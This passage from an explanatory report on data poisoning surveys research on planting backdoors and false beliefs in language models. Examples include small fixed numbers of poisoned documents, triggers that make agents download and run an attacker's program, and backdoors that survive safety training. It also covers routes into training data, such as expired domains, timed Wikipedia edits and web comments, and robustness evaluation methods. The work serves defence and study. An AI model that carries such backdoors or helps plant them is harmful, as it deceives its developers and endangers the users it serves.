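A "near-constant" number allows some variation. Anthropic, whose researchers took part in the work, published a summary with charts showing that 250 documents had the weakest effect on the smallest model, which also took longest to respond. With 500 documents, the effect was similar across the four model sizes by the end of training. The two largest models began to respond after training on roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents, which may explain why 100 were too few.

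The earlier results are consistent with this. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect with a million poisoned tokens but not with 100,000, and Souly and colleagues found a threshold between 168,000 and 420,000. Zhang and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so they could not have separated the effect of the number of poisoned tokens from the effect of their percentage. The two teams also used different kinds of documents, so the agreement is only rough.

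### Varying the mixture

Souly and colleagues then tried a different backdoor on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose developers had published copies from many stages of its training. They resumed training from the halfway point with poisoned samples that taught the model to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned samples the model had trained on, and the amount of clean text mixed in made little difference.

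Packing many poisoned samples into the same batch made each one less effective. A model trains on one batch of samples at a time and changes its parameters once per batch, so 50 poisoned samples in one batch contribute to a single change instead of the 50 changes they would contribute to in separate batches. Souly and colleagues suspect that the number of these changes matters, but they leave the question open.

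In another test, the researchers added batches made up entirely of poisoned samples after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 clean batches. When they kept the size of the training steps the same, four poisoned batches were enough at each point. That is about 4,100 samples, far more than 250. The number needed may barely change as clean data grow, but it depends on the behaviour and on how the samples are arranged.

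A backdoored Pythia model scored within one percentage point of the original on eight standard benchmarks. At first it sometimes also switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger, but further training on clean data soon corrected most of these mistakes. A backdoor is therefore harder to notice when the opponent's documents appear early in training.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, on examples that taught it to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed for the attack. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, mattered much more. When they planted the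 German backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed rose from 20 to 90 as they cut the learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value.

Souly and colleagues also fitted formulas to these results. In the formulas for fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples needed grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size. The formula for Pythia does not include dataset size at all. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit the same range of data, so these are a weak basis for predictions about much larger training sets.

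General damage to a model follows a different rule. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the pretraining text without planting a trigger and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text, Δ. It grew with the poisoning rate ε approximately as

Δ ≈ Cε^a

where C and a are constants fitted to the results. In a simple, smooth model a would be 2. Training on clean data ends at the lowest point of the loss, where the ground is nearly flat, so a small shift in the parameters raises the loss by the square of the shift. Halving the poisoning rate would then cut the damage to a quarter. In the language models a was not a whole number, and it changed with the model's size and the stage of training. Halder and colleagues trace this to rare, extreme examples in the data, which their simplified mathematical model reproduces.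 The damage therefore depends on the share of bad text, which fits the weak results of earlier indiscriminate attacks on neural networks.

### Errors about one subject

Zhang and colleagues also planted false beliefs without any trigger. They wrote comparisons of products and facts, such as whether Texas or California is larger, and filled the poisoned documents with answers an opponent might prefer. After chatbot training, the poisoned models favoured those answers more often than clean models did, including on questions that were not in the training data. Anyone who asks about the subject can get the false answer, without the opponent inserting a trigger into the conversation.

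In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues used a similar method to make models prefer one company to another, for example Boeing to Airbus. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and wrote some of the poison to look like ordinary web page comments. The pretrained models' preferences shifted clearly, and when the poisoning rate was high, the shift was about the same at every model size.

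Daniel Alber and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025 that replacing 0.001 per cent of a training set's tokens with medical misinformation made language models more likely to repeat medical errors. The poisoned models still matched clean ones on the public benchmarks that developers routinely use to test medical language models.

A share that small can be large within one subject, just as the ten planted payments were a large part of the bank's fraud records. If one token in 10,000 belongs to text about a particular drug, poison that makes up 0.001 per cent of all tokens is equal to a tenth of the training text about that drug.

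In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers directly changed 1.1 per cent of a model's weights to insert false biomedical facts, and tested 1,025 of them. The model repeated the false information and still did well on other biomedical tasks. This attack requires access to the model itself, so the result does not show how much false text would have the same effect.

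A way of writing can also act as a trigger. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small Llama models on ordinary instructions, plus a few prompts in African American Vernacular English paired with toxic, stereotyped replies. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the smaller model's replies to prompts in that dialect became markedly more toxic, while its replies to the same prompts in Standard American English changed comparatively little. The people this backdoor harms set it off by writing as they normally do, and a developer who tests only in standard English would miss it.

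### More complicated behaviour and larger models

Gibberish is an easy response to learn, because any random text will do. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the near-constant number of poisoned documents holds for more complex behaviour, such as inserting flaws into code or ignoring safety rules, which earlier work found harder to induce.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test so far of a harmful action. They trained models with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then used clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands on a computer. The planted behaviour was to download and run a program from an address the opponent controlled, so the opponent could change what the program did long after training.

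Researchers compared two triggers for a backdoor planted in AI agents through poisoned pretraining data. One was a string of rare characters that an opponent would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which could turn up in ordinary work on that company's computers. With 0.1 per cent of pretraining tokens poisoned, the largest agent issued the planted command for 92.7 per cent of test prompts with such a path, but only 10.5 per cent of those with the rare characters. The backdoor also worked with file paths that had not appeared in the poisoned documents. Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command.

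A prompt counts as a success in these percentages if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a chance of about 8 per cent on each attempt would produce the 92.7 per cent figure. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that an agent in use will meet the trigger many times, and the opponent needs to succeed only once. However, the measure makes the backdoor look more reliable than it would be on a single attempt.

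Documents that described the planted behaviour in ordinary prose generally worked much better than imitation conversations that demonstrated it. This makes it harder for developers to filter out poison by its format. Earlier pretraining attacks mostly used imitation conversations, so their results may understate what an opponent could do.

The attack still had some success when the poison made up only 0.0005 per cent of the text, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the 420,000 tokens in the 250 gibberish documents. But Hu and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text, so they could not test whether the number of documents needed stays constant as the data grow.

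The largest model in any of these pretraining experiments had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend continues as models grow. The equation for the fraud detector gives some reason to expect the trend to continue, provided the trigger stays rare. But a phrase that never occurs in 260 billion tokens might occur many times in a training set a hundred times larger, and each legitimate use would weaken the backdoor.

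### What later training removes

Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" to mean how well poisoning continues to affect a model after changes such as further training. In the Pythia experiments, at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining slowly weakened the backdoor. The rate depended on how the poisoned samples had been mixed with clean ones, but Souly and colleagues had too few cases to work out why. In fine-tuning, a long run of clean examples after the poisoned ones reduced the attack's success almost to zero.

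Developers also give a pretrained model further training designed to make it helpful and safe. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good answers, while direct preference optimisation uses pairs of answers with one marked as better. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful answers or actions. The table shows what remained of various planted behaviours after clean training of these kinds. One row comes from *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), which studies a backdoor planted during supervised fine-tuning.

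| Source | Planted behaviour | Later clean training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish, repeating private instructions, false beliefs | Supervised fine-tuning, then preference pairs | A measurable effect in all three cases |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answering harmful requests | The same | No consistent loss of safety |
| Souly and colleagues | German replies in Pythia | Examples that taught English replies | Almost nothing |
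| Souly and colleagues | German replies in GPT-3.5 Turbo | Examples that taught English replies | Success below 30% |
| *Sequential Data Poisoning* | Answering harmful requests | Preference pairs | No visible effect of the trigger |
| Graf and colleagues | Preference for a company | Supervised fine-tuning | About 40% of the effect in the smallest model, under 15% in the two largest |
| Hu and colleagues | Running the opponent's program, with a file path as trigger | Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs, reinforcement learning | 92.7% success in the largest model |

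Most of these results fit the explanation that clean training removes a backdoor when it teaches the opposite of the planted behaviour, and otherwise tends to leave it in place. Safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which directly counters a backdoor that makes them comply. Souly and colleagues trained on German questions answered in English, which directly contradicted the behaviour they had planted. By contrast, Hu and colleagues' clean data taught agents to use a computer but did not contradict the poisoned documents' claims about certain file paths. That attack succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 91.3 per cent after training on preferences.

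If this is right, the backdoors most likely to survive are those that developers have not thought of, since nobody writes training examples against them. This explanation is incomplete, though, because in 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic found that some backdoors survived safety training aimed at the planted behaviour itself. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that these backdoors persisted most strongly in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving the training process. Hubinger's team planted them by fine-tuning models on large amounts of malicious data, which gave the team far more control than someone who posts documents on the web has.

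Model size had no consistent effect across these studies. Larger models kept more of the backdoor in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but less of the planted preference in Graf and colleagues' experiments. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more prone to repeating private instructions, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks.

Souly and colleagues did not put their 72 models through chatbot training, so they did not test whether a gibberish backdoor planted with 250 documents would survive it. Zhang and colleagues found that a gibberish backdoor survived chatbot training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used about a million tokens of poison, or 0.001 per cent of the data, which is more than twice the amount in the 250 documents.

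## How manipulated material reaches web-scale training sets

In most of the experiments on language models, the researchers put the poisoned documents into the training data themselves. An outsider has to publish the material somewhere and get a developer to collect it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, complain that hundreds of papers assume an opponent can alter a training set but don't examine how. They found two ways that would work for someone with little money and no inside knowledge.

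### Pictures behind expired web addresses

Large collections of captioned pictures, which developers use to train image generators, are usually published as lists of web addresses and captions. Storing billions of pictures would cost too much, and republishing them could breach privacy or copyright. Each developer downloads the pictures separately and trains on whatever the addresses hold that day, which may not be what the collection's maintainer found there. If a site's owner has let the domain name lapse in the meantime, anyone can buy it and put up different pictures. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning.

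In ten datasets that researchers examined, between 0.3 and 6.5 per cent of the pictures had been hosted on domains that had since expired. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets contain more expired domains, but new ones are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out in August 2022, an opponent could have bought control of 0.1 per cent of it for under $1,000. Its maintainers had spent nearly a year compiling it, and some of the domains had expired before they finished.

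This kind of attack only affects people who download the pictures after the domain changes hands. To find out how many do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests, answering each with an error message so that they poisoned nothing. They counted a download only when a single IP address requested at least 90 per cent of the listed pictures on their domains and at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed pictures. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads.

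The buyer of a domain cannot change the captions, which stay in the maintainer's list, so they must look for pictures whose captions suit the attack. Carlini and colleagues simulated this on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 pictures, 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained a model that matches pictures to words. The model mislabelled a chosen picture in 60 per cent of attempts. Attempts to make a safety filter reject a chosen picture as obscene succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time.

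They also looked for domains that had changed both their owner and their pictures, a possible sign that somebody had already done this. In CC3M, an older dataset, they found one such domain, and its new owner was only showing advertisements. They found nothing malicious in LAION-400M, but they could inspect only a few thousand of the more than four million domains that had changed at least one picture.

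The remedy is to publish each picture's address with a hash, a short code computed from the file that no longer matches if the file changes. Maintainers of six datasets now do this, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional hash check to the program that made about three quarters of the requests they logged. However, of the 2.9 million CC3M pictures still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals, because websites routinely resize and compress their images. Requiring a match therefore discards more than half of the surviving pictures, nearly all of them harmless. Three large datasets released after Carlini and colleagues' paper first appeared did not include hashes.

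### Edits timed to a snapshot

Anyone can put a false statement into Wikipedia, but volunteers often remove it within minutes. Developers, however, train on snapshots, which are complete copies of the encyclopedia that the Wikimedia Foundation publishes regularly. A false statement that is in an article when it is copied stays in that snapshot, even if a volunteer deletes it from Wikipedia ten minutes later. Because the copying follows a predictable schedule, an opponent can make the edit shortly beforehand, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

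"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" estimates that 6.5 per cent of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot of the site if an opponent timed each one to land just before the article was copied. Past snapshots showed that an outsider could predict the time of copying to within about an hour. In 18 months of editing records, roughly a third of the edits that volunteers reversed had stayed up for longer than that. The researchers made no edits themselves. For other languages the estimates ranged from 1 to 25 per cent, with a median of 8.2, and developers of models for those languages often depend more heavily on Wikipedia.

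The paper also describes the 6.5 per cent as a share of all articles that an opponent could poison. This is less realistic because, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, someone who edited hundreds of thousands of articles in a day would soon run into editing limits and blocked accounts. The estimate is more useful as the chance of successfully poisoning one article, about one in fifteen, and is probably an underestimate because an opponent can try again.

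Wikimedia could copy articles in random order, or delay releasing each snapshot while volunteers correct it. By Carlini and colleagues' figures, volunteers catch half of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so waiting a day would leave a fifth as many as waiting five minutes. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the snapshots. A delay would also do little to remove false statements that look true to volunteers, or bad edits in languages with few volunteers.

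### Comments on other people's pages

Wikipedia supplied more than three quarters of the words used to train BERT, an influential language model from 2018, but only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset for training language models. Nearly all the other documents come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. No volunteers check its contents, and there is no trusted original to compare a page with.

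Graf and colleagues, whose models learned to prefer Boeing to Airbus, estimated how often a comment left on someone else's web page would end up in training data of this kind. They multiplied three probabilities:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

Outsiders can get text into training data by commenting on other people's web pages. One estimate of how many pages carry such comments into the data multiplies three figures: the share of pages that have comments, from a sample of about 182,000; the chance that a comment survives when software strips a page down to plain text; and the chance that the page then passes the filters for length, language and quality. The result is 0.13 per cent of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Advertisements also let outsiders put text on other people's pages, but Common Crawl doesn't capture that text because it stores a page before its advertisements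 load.

Since 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, Graf and colleagues conclude that an opponent would have to try commenting on between 100,000 and a million pages, which could be automated. The two results do not fit together well, because the 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens each and the test comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 comments would contain only a small fraction of the poison. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the gibberish attack, the one that needed 250 documents, but about two thirds of the false claims about companies survived.

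To avoid harming real websites, the researchers inserted their comments into stored copies of pages. The estimate therefore does not account for moderators or protections against automated posting, and it assumes that the crawler visits after the comment appears. It is also based on the filters of one open dataset, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

### Contractors, shared models and generated text

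Contractors can manipulate training data without going through the web. Developers pay them to write example answers and to rank a model's answers, and this work goes directly into fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues needed between 20 and 90 examples to plant their German backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which one contractor could easily write. Ranking gives an attacker less control. In 2023 Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr used false rankings to plant a trigger that would make a model comply with any harmful request, and found this considerably harder than planting earlier kinds of backdoor.

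There is little public evidence of sabotage by insiders. In 2024 ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project, but this does not show that the intern poisoned any data.

Many developers start from a model or dataset that someone else has uploaded to a public repository such as Hugging Face. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited an open language model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded it under an account name one letter different from the original developer's, to show how easily others could download it by mistake. Security firms have since found hostile uploads on Hugging Face, but the best-known ones attack the computer that loads them rather than teach a model anything false.

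Text that models write can also poison later models. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) points out that opponents can use a language model to produce misleading pages in bulk with little effort. Developers also add generated text to training sets deliberately, and inspecting it may not be enough to catch problems. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues set up a model to name the owl as its favourite animal and had it write lists of numbers. A second model, trained on those numbers, also began to favour owls. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points, which limits how far an outsider could exploit it.

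### The Pravda network

The most widely reported attempt to influence language models through the web involves about 150 sites known as the Pravda network. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, mostly copied from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. The sites have very few readers, and The Decoder found that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the intended audience was software, and called the practice "LLM grooming".

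A month later, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) published *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, an audit for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. They asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and 33 per cent of the answers repeated the falsehood.

This may have come from live web search rather than poisoned training data, though many people took it as proof of poisoning. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* says that the network's articles enter the training data of major chatbots. NewsGuard's own summary, however, refers to the data that chatbots retrieve. Most chatbots can now search the web before they answer, so they can repeat a page published that morning without any retraining. Nukta reported that seven of the ten chatbots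 cited Pravda articles as their sources, which is what live search would produce.

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a reply published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 questions to four chatbots. They asked each question four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Five questions came from NewsGuard, three concerned false claims that the press had widely debunked, and five closely followed obscure Pravda stories, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported a false claim. The chatbots linked to the Pravda network in 34 answers, but used the link to support a falsehood in only four of them.

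Of the 34 links, 14 appeared in answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 in answers to the obscure ones. Alyukov and colleagues argue that successful grooming would have produced links across all kinds of questions. They attribute the pattern to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search finds whatever else is there. They also criticize NewsGuard for not publishing its full set of questions, for choosing obscure ones, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

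Their figures are good evidence that the chatbots rarely supported these claims in spring 2025, at least in English, but weaker evidence against manipulation. Planted material generally works best on subjects that few honest people write about, such as the rare surname in SpamBayes or the company that does not exist in the voting example. An opponent who invents a story about a laboratory creates the subject and supplies the only articles on it, so the links would cluster around obscure questions whether or not anybody had planned it. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* acknowledges that people can create data voids on purpose, and an article in Lawfare argues that both grooming and data voids occur.

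Neither audit provides much evidence about training, because both used chatbots that could search. A false answer without a link might have come from training data or search results. To separate the two, a researcher could switch search off and compare models trained before and after the articles appeared.

The evidence from 2026 also points mainly to search. NewsGuard repeated its test in January and found that some chatbots had improved while others still spread false stories, according to La Nación's *Advierten por posibles infiltraciones de propagandas rusas en inteligencias artificiales*. In July the British think tank Demos reported on 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported the claims and 52 per cent refuted them.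 Demos calls one of the methods "RAG poisoning", after retrieval-augmented generation, which means answering with the help of a search. The German broadcaster NDR found far less in its test, in which chatbots cited the Pravda network for two of 30 questions, although the network's German site had published more than 800,000 articles in three years, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

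The network's articles may well be in some training sets too, since developers collect so much of the web. Its claims could also enter indirectly through Wikipedia, one of the most common sources of training text. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had regularly used the network's sites as references.

The evidence of intent is better. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises leaked documents that Bloomberg obtained from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under US, British and EU sanctions. The agency planned reference sites for developers to collect as training data, and a campaign aimed at Germany with more than 200,000 web pages and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. These quotas were promises to the agency's funders and don't measure what any model learned. Alyukov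 and colleagues note that such campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

### When the manipulator blames the developer

Artists and website owners also manipulate training data, often because they object to developers taking their work without permission or payment. They fit Skillicorn's definition of opponents because their interests conflict with those of the model's developers, though they would say the developers started the conflict. In 2007, Dutrisac made a similar case for subverting surveillance.

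The best-known tool is Nightshade, which researchers at the University of Chicago built for artists. It slightly alters a picture before the artist posts it. The picture looks much the same to a person, but an image generator trained on it learns the wrong meaning for a word in the caption. A model that trains on enough altered pictures of dogs may start to draw cats when someone asks for a dog. In the researchers' tests, fewer than 100 pictures could corrupt one such request in a version of Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. This small number is enough because even a collection of billions contains relatively few pictures for most words. *Nightshade* (2023) presents the method as a way to push developers to negotiate licences, so it could succeed without corrupting any commercial model if developers decided that paying for clean pictures was cheaper than dealing with altered ones.

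Website owners can also use Nepenthes and Iocaine, two free programs that lead crawlers into an endless supply of meaningless pages. The internet company Cloudflare offers a similar service called AI Labyrinth. All three are meant mainly to waste crawlers' time, and any effect on training is a bonus. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?* says that nobody can prove these tools work on a wide scale, because AI companies clean their data before training and seldom discuss the tools.

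Poison Fountain, a more hostile project that appeared in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to a stream of computer code containing deliberate mistakes, in the hope that models will learn to make them. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the organisers as saying that machine intelligence threatens the human species and that they want to damage it. Better licensing terms would therefore not satisfy them. An anonymous source told *The Register* that the organisers work for large American AI companies. General damage to a model is harder to achieve than a backdoor because it depends on the share of bad text in the training data, and a few hundred websites could supply only a tiny share of what a large developer collects.

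Some people plant false stories for fun. In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo's AI feature told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies after J.D. Vance bit him. The A.V. Club's *Pranksters successfully trick DuckDuckGo's AI into telling people Trump died of rabies* traces the story to a group on the discussion site Reddit that invents news to fool chatbots. A fake news site, apparently run largely by AI, had repeated the story, which made it look confirmed. The false answer again came from live search, but the same posts could reach training sets later. Forsal.pl's *Czy można zmanipulować sztuczną inteligencję?* notes that Reddit has agreements that let Google and OpenAI train on its users' posts.

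Some writers regard deliberate poisoning as civil disobedience. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that it can expose the limits of AI systems, but doubts that it amounts to resistance against the exploitation of creative work or the flood of machine-made content. Poisoning could also hurt bystanders, because if Poison Fountain worked, many of those who ended up with its faulty code would be programmers who had no part in collecting the data.

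## Accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy under attack

A developer whose crawler had collected Poison Fountain's faulty code would normally check the finished model the way the bank checks its fraud detector, by counting errors on data held back from training. This measures how often the model makes mistakes when nobody is trying to cause them. To learn how the model performs against an opponent, the developer has to include attacks in the test.

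### Why held-out data hide the problem

Held-out accuracy is an average. The bank adds up the penalties ℓ(y, f(x)) for its test payments and divides by the number of payments, so a mistake that affects one payment in a million hardly changes the result. A fraudster who knows about the mistake can make every payment exploit it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a measure for evasion that takes this into account:

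the average over test records of [the largest ℓ(y, f(x′)) for any x′ with D(x, x′) < ε]

Here x is the original record, x′ is an altered version, D measures how far apart they are, and ε is the limit on how much the opponent can alter the record. The label y stays the same because disguising a fraudulent record doesn't make it legitimate. For poisoning, the designer has to search over the sets of records that an opponent could plant, and each set produces a different classifier.

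A few hundred or a few thousand random records are enough to estimate an average, but random sampling cannot be relied on to find the worst case. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion inputs. A tester who tries a million random inputs on the second system has only about one chance in a thousand of seeing a failure:

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

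Poisoning can also distort test results when the test data come from the same source as the training data. Suppose the bank tests on 10,000 payments, including 50 that fraudsters made with stolen cards. The cards' owners never check their statements, so the bank has recorded all 50 as legitimate. If a classifier has learned to accept such payments, the bank marks those 50 answers as correct, but it counts 50 false positives against a classifier that blocks them. If the two are otherwise equal, the poisoned classifier's measured accuracy is half a percentage point higher.

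Even testing on clean data would not reveal a backdoor if the data did not contain the trigger, and the models trained on medical misinformation matched clean ones on public benchmarks. Attackers often aim for normal performance on clean data, which Fendley and colleagues list among the measures researchers use to judge a poisoning attack on a language model.

Some poisoning does show up in ordinary tests. In a taxonomy of attacks for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that attacks on availability usually cause a large drop in standard measures such as accuracy. But the operator sees this drop only after training the model, and perhaps only after putting it into use.

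### Putting an opponent into the test

Biggio and colleagues published a four-step security evaluation in 2014. It follows the usual procedure of training on one set of records and testing on another, but changes the records to include a simulated attack.

The designer begins with an attack scenario. She writes down the opponent's goal, knowledge and capability, as in the adversary model described earlier, and works out the best attack that these allow. To make the attack specific enough to simulate, she must state how it changes the proportions of the labels, what share of the records under each label the opponent manipulates, and how the features of those records change.

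Next comes a model of the data under attack. Let X stand for a record's features and Y for its label, either legitimate or malicious. A third variable, A, is T (true) if the opponent manipulated the record and F (false) otherwise. The records under each label are then a mixture of two groups:

p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A=T) p(A=T|Y) + p(X|Y, A=F) p(A=F|Y)

The terms have the following meanings:

- p(X|Y) is the distribution of features that the classifier meets among records with label Y.
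- p(A=T|Y) is the share of those records that the opponent controls.
- p(X|Y, A=T) describes what the manipulated records look like.
- p(A=F|Y) is the remaining share, so the two shares add up to one.
- p(X|Y, A=F) describes the untouched records. It is the same as in the data the designer originally collected.

The last of these keeps the stationarity assumption for records the opponent leaves alone, so the designer only has to invent the manipulated records and can take the rest from existing data.

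The poisoned fraud file from earlier fits this formula. The bank had 100 genuine fraud records with an average score of 10, and the opponent added ten with a score of 60. The share p(A=T|Y) for fraud is 10/110, or about 0.09, and the average of the mixture is

0.09 × 60 + 0.91 × 10 ≈ 14.5

which is the poisoned average that moved the bank's threshold. The designer writes one mixture for the training data and another for the test data. In this attack the share is 0.09 in training and zero in testing, because the opponent's later frauds need no disguise. In pure evasion it is zero in training and above zero in testing.

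In the third step, the designer builds the data sets. She splits the original data in the usual way, for example by cross-validation, and then draws new training and test sets one record at a time. For each record she picks a label according to p(Y), decides whether the record is manipulated according to p(A|Y), and draws its features from the matching group. If she has no formula for the manipulated group, she can draw from a pool of simulated attack records. In some poisoning attacks she has to create these records in sequence, because the best choice for each depends on the ones already planted.

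Finally, she trains and tests the classifier as usual, then repeats the process with stronger attacks. This produces a curve of performance against attack strength, starting at strength zero, which is the ordinary test. A designer can compare how quickly the curves of different classifiers fall.

### Three systems under simulated attack

Biggio and colleagues tried the method on a spam filter, an identity check and a network intrusion detector. They tested the first two against evasion and the intrusion detector against poisoned training data.

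| System | Kind of attack | Manipulated training data | Manipulated test data | What the designer varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Evasion | None | All spam | Number of words changed per message |
| Face and fingerprint check | Evasion | None | All impostors | Which of the two the impostor copies |
| Intrusion detector | Poisoning | Up to half of all records | None | Share of planted records |

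The spam filter experiments used the first 20,000 messages of a public collection, with the earlier half for training and the later half for testing. They compared two learning algorithms, a support vector machine and logistic regression, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. Each of the eight resulting filters adds up a weight for each word a message contains and classifies the message as spam if the total is zero or more.

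The simulated spammer knows every weight. He can add innocent words to a message or misspell suspicious ones, up to a fixed number of changes. Because the filter just adds up the weights of the words, he does best by starting with the change that lowers the score most. Suppose a message scores 3, the word "pills" has a weight of 2 and "meeting" has a weight of −1.8. Writing "pi11s" lowers the score to 1, and adding "meeting" lowers it to −0.8, so the filter lets the message through.

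Biggio and colleagues measured how much spam each filter caught at settings that blocked no more than 10 per cent of legitimate mail. On unaltered messages the eight filters were almost equal, so a designer relying on the ordinary test could have picked any of them. As the spammer changed more words, the filters' performance fell at very different rates. Logistic regression with 20,000 words did clearly best at every strength of attack. But every filter let all the spam through once the spammer could change enough words, between 30 and 50 depending on the filter.

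The identity check scores how well a person's face and fingerprint match the stored record, then combines the two scores. Designers often assume that an impostor would have to copy both. Biggio and colleagues tested this on scores from 517 people. For each simulated impostor, they replaced either the face or the fingerprint score with the victim's own, as if the impostor had copied that trait perfectly.

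At a setting that accepts 90 per cent of genuine users, the system accepted one impostor in 1,000 in the ordinary test, a false acceptance rate of 0.001. The rate rose to 0.10 with a copied face and to about 0.70 with a copied fingerprint. An impostor who could copy one finger perfectly would therefore get in about seven times out of ten without disguising their face.

This happens because the system calculates how much more likely each score is for a genuine user than for an impostor, then multiplies the two results. For example, a very good fingerprint match might be 10,000 times as likely to come from a genuine user, while a poor face match might be 100 times as likely to come from an impostor. Together, they still favour the impostor's claim to be the genuine user by 100 to 1. The rule works well in the ordinary test because impostors there use their own fingers, which almost never match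 so well.

The intrusion detector learns what normal traffic looks like and raises an alarm at anything different enough. It describes each packet of data by how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in it. Operators retrain such detectors on recent traffic, which gives the opponent a chance to influence what they learn. She takes a packet from an intrusion she plans and shuffles its bytes. The shuffled packet has the same byte counts as the original but is no longer harmful, so a filter that looks for known intrusions will not remove it from the training data.

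Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on 20,000 legitimate packets from one day of a web server's traffic, plus varying numbers of planted ones. They tested it on 20,000 legitimate packets from the next day and 205 malicious ones. The designer's choice was between two values of a setting called γ, which determines how quickly the similarity between two records fades with distance:

K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²)

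If the squared distance between two records is 4, their similarity is about 0.14 when γ is 0.5 and 0.96 when γ is 0.01. A large γ makes the detector fit its training data closely, with a small peak around each record, while a small γ gives a smoother model of normal traffic.

On clean data, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. Once planted packets made up about 1 per cent of the training data, it performed worse, and its performance kept falling as their share grew. With γ = 0.01, performance barely changed until the planted share passed 30 per cent. The detector with γ = 0.5 fitted the training data so closely that it formed peaks around the planted packets too, and it therefore accepted the real intrusions that resembled them.

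One per cent of this training set is about 200 packets, roughly one for each intrusion in the test and a trivial amount of traffic on a busy server. Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer has good reason to think an opponent could not plant that much.

### How far to trust a simulation

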